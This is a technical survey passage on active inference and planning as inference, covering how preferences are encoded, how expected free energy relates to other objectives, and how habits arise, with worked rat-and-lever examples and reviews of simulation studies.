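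Another odd result of this second description is that the rat can favour a less reliable lever. With 0.8 on food, a lever that gives food 80% of the time matches C exactly and scores 0, while a lever that always gives food scores 0.223. Under the first description the scores are 0.500 and 0.223, so the rat favours the reliable lever. More generally, Sajid and colleagues point out that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, whereas an agent that matches a distribution also spends time in less preferred states, in proportion to their probability.

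When every policy has the same information gain, the agent only pursues its goals. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) discusses a common type of engineering model where this happens. In this model, a hidden quantity, such as a position, changes linearly and all the noise follows a bell curve, so an action usually shifts the expected position without changing how uncertain it is.

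Corva restores curiosity by making the sensor's accuracy depend on position. In one example, the noise variance at position *x* is 1 + *x*². Staying at 0 gains 0.55 nats of information (units based on natural logarithms), while moving to 2 gains only 0.17. Corva compares this to walking closer to a sign to read it. An active inference agent is therefore curious only if its model lets actions affect how much it can learn.

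### From rewards to preferences

C can express rewards, by the same exponential conversion as in control as inference. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) multiplies the rewards by a number β, which measures how motivated the agent is:

$$C(s) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(s)), \qquad \ln C(s) = \beta\, r(s) + \text{constant}$$

The conversion between rewards and probabilities works for observations too. Only the differences between rewards matter, because probabilities must add up to 1 and so adding the same amount to every reward leaves them unchanged. If C puts 0.8 on food and 0.2 on no food, food is worth ln 4, or 1.39 nats, more than no food. Doubling β raises the difference to 2.77 nats and the probability of food under C to 0.94, which is enough to make the rat favour the known lever.

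As β grows, C concentrates on the states with the highest reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that, in the limit, an agent that can see the state and minimises expected free energy chooses a sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, it picks the one with the most varied future. However, the best fixed sequence may earn less than a plan that reacts to events, as with the light that shows which lever to press. The standard agent is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. For longer plans, that guarantee requires a recursive version called sophisticated inference.

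A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one outcome, and a soft goal spreads it out. Even a hard goal has to leave some probability on every outcome that could occur, or the risk becomes infinite. If C gave "no food" zero probability, both levers would have infinite risk and the rat could not rank them.

At the other extreme, C can be flat. Sajid and colleagues tested this in a game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake, a 3×3 grid, to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The frisbee and the hole each occupy one of two squares, so finding either one shows where the other is. An agent that preferred the frisbee averaged 99.9 points out of 100 when the squares stayed the same. An agent with flat preferences averaged 50 because it ended up in the hole half the time, since falling in was just as informative as finding the frisbee. Once this agent had learned the layout, it had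 nothing left to explore and no longer acted purposefully.

### Preferring states or observations

Modellers define goals over observations, such as the rat seeing food, or over states, such as the rat being at a generous lever. For a goal over states, the risk term compares predicted states with preferred states, and the ambiguity term stays the same.

Champion and colleagues show that if both kinds of preference come from a single distribution that agrees with table A, the score based on states is never lower than the score based on observations, and they conclude that minimising the first also minimises the second. But the two scores can rank policies differently. Suppose the rat's preferences are 1/2 for being at the known lever, 1/2 for being at a generous unfamiliar lever and 0 for being at a stingy one. This implies a preference for food of 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.8, the same as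 before. The unfamiliar lever is still better when judged by observations, but its risk is infinite when judged by states, because it might be stingy, so a rat that uses the score based on states takes the known lever.

Some preferences over observations also have no counterpart over states. No state in the box gives food with probability above 0.9, so no mixture of states could match a preference of 0.95 for food. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states that produce an observation with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The two states would need probabilities of 2 and −1 to match a preference of 0.8 for this observation. An agent can still use such a preference if its score is based only on observations.

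### Hard, soft and shaped goals compared

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri tested what difference the form of C makes. Their agents had to cross an empty 3×3 grid from the top left to the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. An episode had five steps, so an agent could reach the goal only on the last one, and only 6 of the 256 policies got there.

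Each agent had either a hard goal or a soft one, with soft goals spreading the probability according to distance from the goal. Its preferences were either the same at every step or set by "goal shaping", which gives each step a different preference distribution to mark out a route. Ten agents of each of the four kinds trained for 200 episodes.

| | Hard goals | Soft goals |
|---|---|---|
| With shaping | All agents succeed from episode 8 onwards | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
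| Without shaping | At the goal 14.2% of the time, out of a possible 20% | At the goal 15% of the time |

Shaped agents did best because they were already given a route, but they kept to that one route and learned less about the grid. Agents without shaping eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a route.

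Without shaping, success also dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. By then the agents were giving some failing policies better scores than successful ones. Torresan and colleagues traced this to the risk term. Made-up numbers show how it happens. Suppose C puts 0.92 on the goal square and 0.01 on each of the other eight:

- If the agent is certain it will be on the goal square, the risk for that step is ln(1/0.92) = 0.08.
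- If it is certain it will be on one particular wrong square, the risk is ln(1/0.01) = 4.61.
- If it has no idea where it will be, and gives each square 1/9, the risk is 1.91.

A route the agent knows well passes through three other squares before the goal, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. A policy whose results are completely unknown looks better, with a total risk of 4 × 1.91 = 7.6. Hard goals with shaping remove this problem because each square on the route is the preferred one at that step, and the route's total risk falls to about 0.3. Soft goals reduce the problem by lowering the risk of squares near the goal.

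The agents without shaping still reached the goal in most episodes, partly because they added up the probabilities of policies for each action instead of following the single most probable policy. The mistake also helped somewhat, by leading agents to try unfamiliar policies and learn where they led. But it means that a policy with low risk does not always lead to the goal. The grid is very small, and Torresan and colleagues leave larger problems and preferences over observations for future work.

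### Subgoals in a maze

Goal shaping requires someone to know the route, but in *Planning and navigation as active inference* (Kaplan and Friston, 2018), the agent works out its own intermediate goals. It explores an 8×8 maze with eye movements, and can see only where it is looking and whether that square is open. It chooses among 25 policies, each two moves long, so it cannot plan the whole way to a distant target.

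Kaplan and Friston first gave the subject no preferences. It still explored the maze efficiently, rarely crossing its own path. The subject always knew its location, so it had nothing to learn about the current state, but it could learn which squares were open. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) calls information gained about hidden states "salience" and information gained about the model's parameters "novelty". Only novelty was available in this maze, and a square stopped being attractive once the subject had visited it.

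They then added a target. The subject recalculates its preferences after every two moves, using its current beliefs about which squares are open:

cost of a square = 16 if the subject is unlikely to reach it from where it starts the two moves − ln(probability of reaching it from the target)

Cost here means the negative log preference, and "unlikely" means a probability below about 0.05. A cost of 16 makes a square about nine million times less preferred. The most attractive square is therefore one the subject can reach soon and that is well connected to the target. As the subject moves, squares further ahead become the most attractive, until the target itself is.

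In a familiar maze, the subject took the shortest path. When it had to learn the maze while looking for the target, it largely ignored the target at first and investigated nearby squares, some of them closed. By its fourth search, it took the shortest path. Kaplan and Friston attribute this behavior to a single score that combines curiosity and goal-seeking, with no separate rule for switching between them.

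But much of the planning in this simulation happens when the preferences are computed. Working out which squares connect to the target means searching backwards through the maze, which Kaplan and Friston acknowledge is a simple form of backward planning. C therefore includes what the subject believes about the maze as well as where it wants to end up. If the subject learns that a square on the route is closed, its preferences change even though the target is the same.

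Poschl makes preferences depend on context in a different way. The agent has a small set of "value profiles", each combining preferences, habits and precision. Each hidden state is linked to one profile, and if the agent is unsure which state it is in, it mixes the profiles in proportion to its beliefs. A change in its beliefs can therefore change what it pursues, even though the profiles stay the same.

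### Who chooses the preferences?

In most studies the modeller chooses C. Sajid and colleagues set the preferences in the frozen lake by hand, at +4 nats for the reward and −4 for the hole, which makes the reward about 3,000 times more preferred than the hole. Kaplan and Friston call their formula a heuristic and say that many others would have been plausible. They hoped to test later which one best explained real people's behaviour. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* describes a software package for building these agents in which the user must supply only A and B, so C is optional.

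Some researchers have agents learn C from experience, but Torresan and colleagues say that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so someone has to specify it in advance. They compare this to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. Hard goals resemble rewards that come only at the end of a task, soft goals resemble rewards for getting closer, and reinforcement learning also has a version of goal shaping. Researchers who apply active inference to larger problems often take the reward from an existing reinforcement learning task and treat it as an observation that the agent prefers to be high.

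## Whether goal-seeking follows from inference alone

The modeller usually has to supply the preferences, but proponents of active inference claim that one imperative, to minimise free energy, is enough to explain how an agent perceives, plans and explores. Control as inference starts from the same mathematics but produces agents that behave differently, which is a reason to check where the differences come from.

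### Goals as likelihoods and goals as priors

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes three differences between the theories. Control as inference usually learns a rule that gives an action for each state, while active inference scores fixed sequences of actions. Control as inference also usually assumes that the agent can see the state. Neither difference is fundamental, and Millidge and colleagues removed both by rewriting each theory in the other's form. They could not remove the third difference, which is how goals enter the model.

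In control as inference, the goal is a likelihood, the probability of success given the state and the action. Active inference has no success variable. It replaces the ordinary distribution over observations with one that favours certain observations, such as food, so the goal is a prior.

Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\ln P(o|s) - \ln P(o) = \ln P(s|o) - \ln P(s)$$

The right-hand side, averaged over the states and observations that the agent predicts, is the information gain. Replacing the likelihood of an observation with its prior therefore changes the objective by exactly that amount. Millidge and colleagues confirmed that this replacement causes the difference by building a version of active inference with the preferences in the likelihood. This version had the same objective as ordinary control as inference and no longer had a drive to seek information.

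They conclude that agents using control as inference explore only at random, through the entropy of their policy, whereas active inference agents seek information they lack. This is slightly too strong, because when they extended control as inference to agents that cannot see the state, its objective gained a penalty for ambiguity. In the two-lever example from the previous section, suppose C gives food a probability of 0.8 and rewards equal the logarithms of C. The unfamiliar lever's expected reward is then 0.139 lower, but its ambiguity is 0.143 lower, so it scores slightly higher overall.

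Millidge and colleagues also draw a philosophical contrast between control as inference and active inference. In their reading, control as inference keeps perception and control separate, because the agent maintains an unbiased model of the world and then uses it to plan. Active inference mixes the two, since the agent's model is biased towards its preferences being fulfilled and the agent acts to make the biased predictions true.

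Whether a goal distorts perception depends on the details of each scheme, not just on whether the goal is placed in the likelihood or the prior. Plain conditioning on success distorts a control-as-inference agent's beliefs about a gamble, and the designer has to hold the dynamics fixed to prevent this. The standard active inference agent perceives using only tables A, B and D, and uses C, its table of preferences, only to score policies. For this reason, Champion and colleagues argue that the preferences are not part of the generative model.

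### Carrying free energy into the future

Variational free energy concerns observations that the agent already has, so it cannot rank plans without some extension. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) sets out the usual argument for expected free energy, which is a *reductio ad absurdum*. A creature that minimises free energy acts on its beliefs about what it will do. If it did not believe that it would choose policies that minimise free energy, it would infer and carry out other policies, and so would not be a creature that minimises free energy. It must therefore believe that it will choose policies with low expected free energy.

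The argument depends on the assumption that expected free energy is variational free energy applied to the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. They require that minimising a true extension should bring the agent's beliefs closer to the Bayesian posterior, and that the extension should be an upper bound on surprise, as variational free energy is.

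To get such a quantity, they keep the formula for variational free energy, apply it to a future time and average over the observations that the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF). With $\tilde{P}$ for a model that has the agent's preferences built in, it differs from expected free energy in one term:

$$\text{FEF} = E_{Q(o,s|\pi)}[\ln Q(s|o) - \ln \tilde{P}(o,s)]$$

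$$G = E_{Q(o,s|\pi)}[\ln Q(s|\pi) - \ln \tilde{P}(o,s)]$$

The free energy of the future contains the agent's belief about the state after the observation, and expected free energy contains its belief before. The difference between these beliefs, on average, is the information gain, so

$$G = \text{FEF} - \text{information gain}$$

On this analysis, expected free energy includes curiosity because it is defined to include it. Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They split it into how well the states account for the observations, which the agent tries to improve, and the information gain, which it tries to keep small. These terms correspond to accuracy and complexity in variational free energy.

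The levers show that the second part of their argument depends on where the goal goes. The known lever offers no information and scores 0.639 under every version. The unfamiliar lever scores as follows, with lower being better:

| Unfamiliar lever | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prior over observations | 0.778 | 0.573 |
| Goal in the likelihood | 0.983 | 0.778 |

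When the goal is in the prior, the free energy of the future is the negative of the pragmatic value, so the rat is indifferent to information. Putting the goal in the likelihood instead gives the rat a penalty of 0.205 for learning something. Only one of the four versions makes the rat try the unfamiliar lever, and the modeller has to make two separate decisions to get that version.

Expected free energy also fails the requirement about surprise. Given the rat's preferences, the unfamiliar lever has an expected surprise of 0.778, which is higher than its expected free energy of 0.573. Lowering expected free energy therefore doesn't limit how large the expected surprise can be, as lowering an upper bound would. So the free energy principle gives an agent no obvious reason to minimise expected free energy in particular.

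Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants. Once an observation has arrived, this quantity reduces to variational free energy, provided that the agent does not want the present to be different. One objective can then serve for both perception and planning. It contains the same information gain as expected free energy, and they suggest that many agents could use it with little other change.

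But the replacement also leaves out the penalty for ambiguity. If the agent's inferences are exact, only the risk remains, so the rat goes back to the known lever, even though the information-gain term is unchanged. Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy, and leave open which objective, if any, the free energy principle requires.

### Treating the future as hidden

Parr and Friston had published a possible answer a year earlier. They treat future observations as hidden states, about which the agent has beliefs in the same way as it has beliefs about the contents of a closed food hopper. The preferences become part of the generative model, as a prior over those observations. The agent then minimises a single quantity, generalised free energy. For the past this equals variational free energy, and for the future it is

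complexity + risk + ambiguity

where complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs about future states depart from the transition probabilities in its model.

Parr and Friston's scheme is more unified, but it does not produce curiosity from inference alone. If future observations and states are both hidden, an ordinary variational free energy would contain the entropy of the agent's joint belief about them. Parr and Friston instead add the entropy of its belief about observations to the entropy of its belief about states, while still averaging over the joint belief. This sum ignores what observations reveal about states, so it exceeds the joint entropy by exactly the information gain. The formula therefore subtracts the same quantity that Millidge and colleagues identified, but in a different place. Parr and Friston trace the information-seeking part of the formula to this mismatch.

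Because their scheme puts preferences in the model, the preferences also affect what the agent expects to happen. Parr and Friston compared the old and new schemes in a simulated maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm. A cue in a third arm showed which. The agent could not leave the left or right arm after entering it. Both agents went to the cue first and then to the correct arm. But at the start, the agent with expected free energy predicted that it would stay at the cue, while the agent with generalised free energy predicted that it would end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward.

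Parr and Friston describe this as an optimistic distortion and suggest that adaptive behaviour needs it. They write that without the belief that we will eat dinner, we would have no reason to shop for ingredients. But in their own simulation, the agent that did not expect to end up at the reward got there just as well, which counts against the idea that adaptive behaviour needs the distortion.

The new scheme also brings active inference closer to its rival, control as inference. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge and colleagues say that attaching the preferences as an extra factor is very similar to attaching optimality variables, and suggest that generalised free energy may simply be control as inference.

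### The unification problem

Another way to defend expected free energy would be to find one definition from which all its forms follow, together with a reason for accepting that definition. Champion and colleagues call this the unification problem. They separate a forecast distribution, which holds what the agent predicts, from a target distribution, which holds what it wants, and look for a definition that yields four forms found in the literature:

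- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- information gain and pragmatic value
- an entropy term, which favours policies that could lead to many different states, and an energy term, which favours preferred states with predictable observations

Starting from risk over observations yields all four forms, although the two that use preferences over states are only upper bounds on the others. But no one has rigorously justified that starting point. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook does justify starting from risk over states, but only two of the forms follow from that. Its justification also assumes that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, so it explains how an agent with goals might score its plans, but not why the agent seeks goals.

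To recover all four forms, Champion and colleagues also have to assume that states produce observations in the target distribution exactly as they do in the agent's model of the world. This rules out any preference over observations that no mixture of states could match, such as the rat's preference for being fed every time. That is an odd restriction on a theory of goals, since people often want things they can't guarantee.

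The restriction disappears if every state produces its own distinct observation. Champion and colleagues discuss a 2023 derivation by Friston and others that uses a special case of this kind. It starts from the physics behind the free energy principle and considers systems with almost no random fluctuations, for which all four forms agree. These systems have no ambiguity to avoid, but Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term so that an agent in a noisier world will seek out situations where it can predict its observations. That may be a sensible design, but the derivation does not extend to the cases where the term makes a difference.

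Champion and colleagues point out that none of this prevents a modeller from building a working agent. The modeller can choose preferences over states or over observations and use the matching score. But they deny that the different scores are interchangeable, and they write that researchers now recognise variational and expected free energy as very different quantities.

### What plain inference leaves out

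In June 2026, Nuijten and colleagues gave the most explicit account so far of what separates inference from planning. They start with a model of the future that includes the agent's preferences and minimise its variational free energy, which is plain marginal inference. They then work out which entropy terms turn this into other ways of planning.

In the table, θ is any fixed but unknown feature of the world, such as where the holes are in a frozen lake. The agent minimises the total, so a positive term is a penalty and a negative term is a bonus.

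| Objective | Terms added at each step |
|---|---|
| Plain inference | None |
| Cross-entropy planning | $+H(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$ |
| Risk-minimising planning | $+H(a_t \mid s_{t-1}) - H(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$ |
| Planning with expected free energy | $+H(a_t \mid s_{t-1}) - H(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t) + 2H(o_t \mid s_t, \theta) - H(o_t \mid s_t)$ |

The term for actions, called the planning correction, removes the bonus that plain inference gives for random choices. Cross-entropy planning maximises expected reward. Adding the term for states makes the agent match its preferred distribution instead of pursuing only the best state.

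The observation terms introduce curiosity. One copy of *H*(*o*|*s*,θ) penalises ambiguity. The other combines with −*H*(*o*|*s*) to reward novelty, which is how much an observation is expected to reveal about θ. If θ is whether the unfamiliar lever is generous or stingy, the rat's uncertainty about food is 0.673 when it does not know θ and 0.468 when it does. The difference of 0.205 is the same information gain as before.

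Nuijten and colleagues prove that the correction terms for states and observations are exactly what turns plain inference into an objective based on expected free energy. This objective still does not plan over policies without the planning correction, so an active inference agent needs both kinds of correction.

To see what the terms do in practice, they built agents for three small grid worlds. All the agents use versions of belief propagation, an algorithm that computes probabilities by passing messages between parts of a model.

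In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid with hidden holes. It gets a reading for every square, but readings are less reliable for distant squares. It can use a step to switch on a scanner that makes all later readings nearly certain. In RockSample, three rocks on a 4×4 grid are each good or bad. The agent can check a rock from a distance, collect it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold while avoiding a pit and a monster, with 25 possible layouts. A scan improves its readings for only one step, and even a perfect reading may fit several layouts.

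They also tested a method of their own from earlier work, which recalculates the curiosity terms between rounds of inference and leaves out novelty. Averages over 1,000 episodes were:

| Method | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: reward | RockSample: good rocks collected | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.5% |
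| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Planning with expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 98.7% | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, the scanner permanently reduces ambiguity, so an agent that penalizes ambiguity will switch it on even without a novelty term. In the rock-collecting task, checking a rock gives only a single reading, and an agent without the novelty term assigns no value to it. Collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average, so every agent but one walked straight to the exit. In Wumpus World, where movement is slightly unreliable, the term for states also helped, but the terms for observations again made a large difference.

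The planning correction made little difference by itself, raising the success rate from 51.9% to 54.5% in Frozen Lake, which is within the margin of error, and from 1.2% to 5.5% in Wumpus World. No agent was tested with the curiosity terms but without the planning correction, so only the mathematics supports the claim that an agent needs both. Nuijten and colleagues designed the tasks so that gathering information would help, and they had to tune one setting of the algorithm by hand for each environment.

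An agent also does not need to value information separately to do well at RockSample. The reward of 4.01 is ordinary reward, which the agent earned by checking rocks and then acting on the readings. A reward maximiser that could plan how to respond to each possible reading would do at least as well. The agents in these experiments cannot do this, because they hold their beliefs about θ fixed while planning. They learn from a reading when it comes, but their plans do not account for how it will change their later actions. The novelty term makes up for this by giving the reading a value in advance.

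The results support a limited version of the claim about a single imperative. An objective that makes an agent pursue goals and gather information can be written as variational inference with extra entropy terms, but variational inference without those terms mostly fails on these tasks. Nuijten and colleagues describe the entropy terms as one of three modelling choices, alongside the model itself and which variables the agent controls, infers or observes. They attribute everything specific to active inference to the choice of entropy terms.

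These choices may not be arbitrary. The planning correction has a good independent reason, since an agent chooses its actions and does not have to average over bad ones. The case for the information terms is weaker, because minimising variational free energy does not determine whether an agent values information for its own sake or only as far as it helps with something else.

### When active inference maximises reward

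A standard active inference agent is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, even with extremely strong preferences. The guarantee in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* also requires the agent to know how actions change states and which states are rewarding, and to make exact inferences.

The trouble with longer plans is that the standard agent adds up the scores of whole action sequences. These include later actions that it would never take once it saw how things had turned out. The recursive version, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and counts only the best action in each state:

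$$G(a_t \mid s_t) = D_{KL}[\,Q(s_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)\,\|\,C(s_{t+1})\,] + E[\,G(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,]$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action with the lowest score in the state the agent reaches. This formula is for an agent that can see the state, and an agent that cannot also needs the ambiguity term. With extremely strong preferences, the procedure becomes backward induction, the classical method for finding the best plan, and so it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. In practice, sophisticated inference generally relies on approximate inference when states are hidden, so it may fall short of this.

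The equivalence also changes the role of curiosity. With preferences this strong, the terms for information only break ties. The agent still gathers information, but only because it expects the information to lead to more reward.

A reward maximiser that plans with its own future learning in mind is called Bayes-optimal. Such planning explains why a rat that wants only food tries the unfamiliar lever only when it has at least four presses left. The first press loses it 0.1 of a portion of food on average. What it learns from that press gains it nothing with one press left, 0.03 of a portion with two, 0.09 with three and 0.16 with four.

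By contrast, the information gain in expected free energy is 0.205 however many presses remain. So if a rat scores only the next press, no fixed preference for food will make it explore with four presses left but stop exploring with one. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* reaches a similar view from the mathematics, suggesting that optimal exploration probably requires a model of several connected steps and of how the agent learns between them.

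## Model-free and model-based control as two ways of computing one answer

The agents in the previous sections all plan by using a model to predict where actions lead. The model-free driver from the commuting example instead relies on stored values alone. Planning as inference has an account of both drivers, and the claim that it unifies habit and planning depends on that account.

According to the account, both drivers approximate the same posterior over actions given success. The model-based driver computes it again at each junction by iterative inference, while the model-free driver has trained a function that returns the answer directly. Researchers call the second method amortised inference, because the agent does the computation for training in advance and spreads it over every later use.

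### Computing afresh and computing in advance

Suppose the rat's box has a lever that always brings food and a chain that always brings water. The rat is hungry, so food has a reward of 0 and water a reward of −3. With equal priors, the posterior for the lever is 0.95, as it was for the better road.

An iterative method might start by giving the lever and the chain a probability of 1/2 each and improve this guess in rounds. The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) start at 0 and should end at 3. If each round covers half the remaining distance, they go to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63, and the probability of the lever rises to 0.82, 0.90 and 0.93. To do this, the rat needs its model to work out what the lever and the chain bring. The answer holds for this state and goal, and the rat starts again next time.

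An amortised method instead trains a function, usually a neural network, that turns states into action probabilities. Training adjusts the network over many recorded experiences until its outputs score well on average. The trained network then gives the lever a probability of 0.95 in a single pass, without using a model of the environment.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* points out that the two methods have subtly different objectives. Iterative inference optimises the answer for the current state, while amortised inference optimises a function's average performance over a dataset. For example, a network might be unable to distinguish the rat's box from a second one in which the lever brings water and the chain brings food. If three quarters of the rat's experience comes from the first box, the network's best log-odds for pressing the lever are 3/4 × 3 − 1/4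 × 3 = 1.5. The rat then presses the lever with probability 0.82 in both boxes, when the right probabilities are 0.95 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, discusses this kind of loss as the "amortisation gap".

In control, the gap is often reversed. Millidge reports that trained policies generally performed better than planners, and gives two reasons. A planner has to find a whole sequence of actions, which is harder than finding one. The usual planners also represent their plans with a single bell curve. If there are two good routes round an obstacle, a curve centred between them could send the agent into the obstacle.

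Stored values fit the account as well as stored policies do. A planner can compute Levine's *Q* for each state and action by working backwards, or an agent can train a network to return *Q* directly. As the temperature approaches zero, the network's training rule becomes ordinary Q-learning. The model-free driver's 10 and 7 are then saved copies of the numbers the model-based driver works out at the junction.

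Millidge says the distinction between iterative and amortised inference maps onto the one between model-based and model-free control "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)". In a model-based agent, the planner does the iterative inference, but the model it uses is often a network trained across a dataset, and so amortised. Whether a method infers one action or a whole sequence is a separate choice. Most model-free methods amortise single actions, and most planners infer sequences iteratively, but other combinations are possible. Some methods from control theory compute a new policy for each state. A network could also learn to return whole sequences without planning, which *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* compares to the fixed action patterns of animals.

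### A planner that starts from a habit

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, built an agent that uses both kinds of inference. They share a generative model and an objective, which is Levine's lower bound on the log probability of success, so neither kind of inference counts on luck. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A policy network takes the current state and returns a bell curve over actions. The mean is its best guess, and the variance is its uncertainty.
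2. A learned transition model predicts the next state, the network returns a curve for that state, and so on over a horizon of seven steps.
3. A planner samples 500 action sequences from these curves, predicts how much reward each would bring, and shifts the curves towards the better sequences. It repeats this for several rounds.
4. The agent takes the first action in the resulting plan, observes where it ends up and starts again.

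A good first guess reduces the number of refinement rounds needed. If a network's first guess for the hungry rat is 0.9 for the lever, one round of refinement raises it to 0.93, a figure that took three rounds to reach from scratch.

Tschantz and colleagues first tested the agent on a small task in which a point has to cross a square through a gap in a wall. Early on, the network's curves were wide and had little effect on the final plan. As the network learned, the curves narrowed and planning changed them less, until it made almost no difference. They describe this as a gradual shift from a model-based to a model-free algorithm.

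The agent still plans at every step, so the shift is in which process determines the action. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the agent could save computation by stopping planning once the network is certain enough, but their algorithm does not do this.

In this design, the network gives one action for one state, so the agent needs the transition model even to turn the network's output into a sequence of actions. Only the first action depends on the current state alone, so an agent that did not plan could take that action without a model.

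The network's training also depends on the model. A planner rejects hundreds of poor actions before it acts, so the record of what the agent did contains few mistakes. A network trained on this record becomes too optimistic, because it never learns how badly other actions turn out. Tschantz and colleagues therefore trained it on the sequences the planner had simulated, including the bad ones, and found this crucial. The agent's apparent trial-and-error habit thus comes largely from simulated errors. Millidge adds that simulated sequences mislead the network when the transition model is poor.

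They then tested the hybrid on Half-Cheetah, a standard task in which the agent controls the joints of a simulated two-legged runner and earns reward for speed. The hybrid learned faster and ended up performing better than both the planner alone and soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm that trains the hybrid's network. However, the planner scored lower than planners had in earlier work, which Tschantz and colleagues attribute to using fewer parameters. Because the hybrid contains the same planner, the comparison still shows that the network's first guess helped, but not that the hybrid would beat a well-tuned planner. It also covers only one benchmark.

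### Habits as priors, stored plans and simple models

Millidge suggests another way to combine the two, which is to use the trained policy as the planner's prior over actions, so that the planner pays a penalty for departing from it. Active inference has something similar in table E, a prior over policies that represents habit:

$$P(\pi) \propto E(\pi)\,\exp(-\gamma\, G(\pi))$$

*Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* treats habit learning as slow inference about the model's parameters rather than its hidden states. In a simple version, the agent starts with a count of 1 for each policy, adds 1 whenever it follows that policy, and makes E proportional to the counts. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, from May 2026, also models human habits as growing stronger with repetition.

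If the rat's preferences are its exponentiated rewards and it can see what it gets, the expected free energies of the lever and the chain differ by 3. With γ at 1 and no habit, the probability of the lever is again 0.95. After 50 presses, the habit term E adds ln 51 = 3.93 to the lever's log-odds. If the rat then becomes thirsty, planning favours the chain by 3, so the lever's log-odds are 3.93 − 3 = 0.93 and its probability is 0.72. With γ at 2, planning would outweigh habit and the probability would be 0.11.

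E records how often the agent has followed each policy, whether or not the policy worked, and makes familiar policies more probable. It therefore changes the planner's answer and is not an amortised version of it. The counts reflect good planning only if the agent planned well when it built them up.

In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* (Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo, 2019), a simulated rat stores the results of its planning as it runs a maze with two successive forks and four possible reward locations. After calculating the expected free energy of its policies, it saves their probabilities for each state. If a saved policy has a probability above 0.9, the rat uses it without evaluating the policies again.

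The reward stayed in one place for 20 trials and then moved. The rat began relying on saved policies around the fifth trial. After the reward moved, the rat kept going to the old location for a few trials. Even the correct location had no reward 5% of the time, so one failure was only weak evidence of a change. Once the rat inferred that something had changed, it went back to planning, and by about trial 30 it had formed a new habit.

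Maisto and colleagues also tested two versions in which the rat checks its saved policies later, either during planning or while evaluating policies. These averaged 0.0060 and 0.0083 seconds per trial, compared with 0.0054 for the fastest version, but they take the current context into account. Under the fastest version, for example, someone who hears that the coffee machine is broken would still try to use it, because they would choose before considering the news.

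Saving policies in this way differs from model-free learning. The rat stores how probable each policy is, rather than how much reward an action brings. It also has to plan before it has anything to save, whereas many theories assume that model-free and model-based systems learn side by side. An earlier paper, *Active inference and learning*, similarly treats habits as the parts of goal-directed behaviour that stay constant. The agent learns a fixed mapping from each state to the next, on the assumption that the best move doesn't depend on the time or context.

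FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2014), in *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation*, explain habits without amortisation or storage. In their account, the brain has several models of the same situation, and a habit is what it does when a simple one dominates. It weights each model by its evidence, which is accuracy minus complexity. Invented scores show how control could shift:

| | Detailed model | Simple model |
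|---|---|---|
| Early: accuracy − complexity | −12 − 6 = −18 | −22 − 1 = −23 |
| Early: weight | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Late: accuracy − complexity | −4 − 6 = −10 | −6 − 1 = −7 |
| Late: weight | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The detailed model still predicts better after training, but no longer by enough to justify its complexity. FitzGerald and colleagues propose this explanation as an improvement on the idea that the less uncertain system takes control. In most experiments on habits, an animal only has to learn something like "the lever brings food", and it is hard to see why an explicit model of this would remain uncertain. They note that a well-known simulation of the uncertainty account needed arbitrary noise in the planner for habits to take over.

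FitzGerald and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis that still needs simulations and experiments. It also relies on a link between complexity and effort. Complexity here measures how far a model's beliefs have to move from their priors, not how long it takes to compute an answer. They argue that complexity and effort are likely to increase together in a brain, since a more complex model would need more neurons.

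### Repeated goals that turn into habits

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) models habit with a Bayesian prior and planning with the corresponding posterior. The agent has an "intention", a hidden variable made up of four numbers, which it uses to choose its movements and predict what it will see. The prior over intentions depends only on what the agent has observed so far, and produces habitual behaviour. The posterior also depends on a goal, which is an image the agent is trying to see, and produces goal-directed behaviour. A single policy network turns either kind of intention into movement, so both kinds of behaviour use the same motor skills.

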